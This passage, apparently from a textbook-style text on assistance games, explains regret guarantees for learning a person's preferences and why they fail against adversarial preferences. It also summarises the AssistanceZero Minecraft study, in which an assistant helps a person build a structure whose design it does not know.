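The obstacle here is computation, not a shortage of interactions. A computer can compare all 400 menus that are possible with two buttons and 20 formats, but computation matters when the person has many possible actions and the assistant has many possible responses to each.

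A different problem appears if the person's preferences respond to the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider three or more preferences with one signal too few to distinguish them all, where the pair earns 1 if the assistant identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. An opponent who knows the history but not the next random choices can always find a preference that the pair communicates correctly at most half the time. The reason is that the person and the assistant choose independently, given the history, so they can't randomise between conventions without sometimes using different ones. Looking back, one fixed convention would have succeeded in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. The loss compared with the best convention is therefore at least

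(N − 2)/(2N) · T,

which is T/6 for three preferences. With five or more preferences, the same argument rules out even the weaker goal of earning a share 1 − 1/e of the best total, because 0.63 × 4/5 is already more than 1/2. Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant, so this doesn't show that learning from them is hopeless. It does mean that a guarantee has to limit how preferences can react to what the assistant does.

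The positive results also depend on two strong assumptions. First, the assistant must see the reward in every round. Without the reward, an assistant that saw headings and paragraphs equally often couldn't tell which convention the person was following, just as it couldn't tell whether a tap meant approval. Second, the person must follow the prescribed algorithm, which requires them to know the reward function, optimise over fractional menus and draw at random from the result. If the person always writes a first paragraph out of habit, the assistant can still learn its best response to that habit, but the pair earns 0.65 instead of 0.9.

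Under these assumptions, the assistant only has to learn which response works after each action, and doesn't need to recover θ or the reward function. As a result, an assistant that has learned to follow a heading with a short version can't predict whether the person would prefer something it has never tried. If a newcomer used the opposite convention, it would also always choose the wrong length until it had seen enough rewards to relearn its responses.

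### Assistance with an enormous number of goals

The regret bounds don't depend on the number of preferences N, but the running time is polynomial in N, which is too slow to be useful when there are too many preferences to list. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case in the computer game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing the design, and there are on the order of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Earlier research on assistance games mostly considered a small number of possible reward functions.

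They trained the assistant with a fixed model of the person, obtained by imitation learning, and tested it on structures it hadn't seen in training. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, produced more effective assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In these tests, the simulated person took about 158 actions per structure, and the assistant was responsible for about 27% of the goal.

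If all 10⁴⁰⁰ designs were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits, or more than eight bits for each of the person's actions. An assistant can be useful long before it identifies the design, because a half-built wall may show where the next block goes while leaving most of the design open. The designs also have regularities that a trained network can use, whereas the worst-case theory allows any reward function.

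Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prescribe how the person learns and prove a guarantee for every reward function and every sequence of preferences fixed in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues instead build a model that copies how people behave, and measure how well the assistant performs with it. Because the model doesn't adapt to the assistant, their figures leave out the benefit of any convention that a person and an assistant develop together. The figures apply to a real person only as far as the model is accurate.
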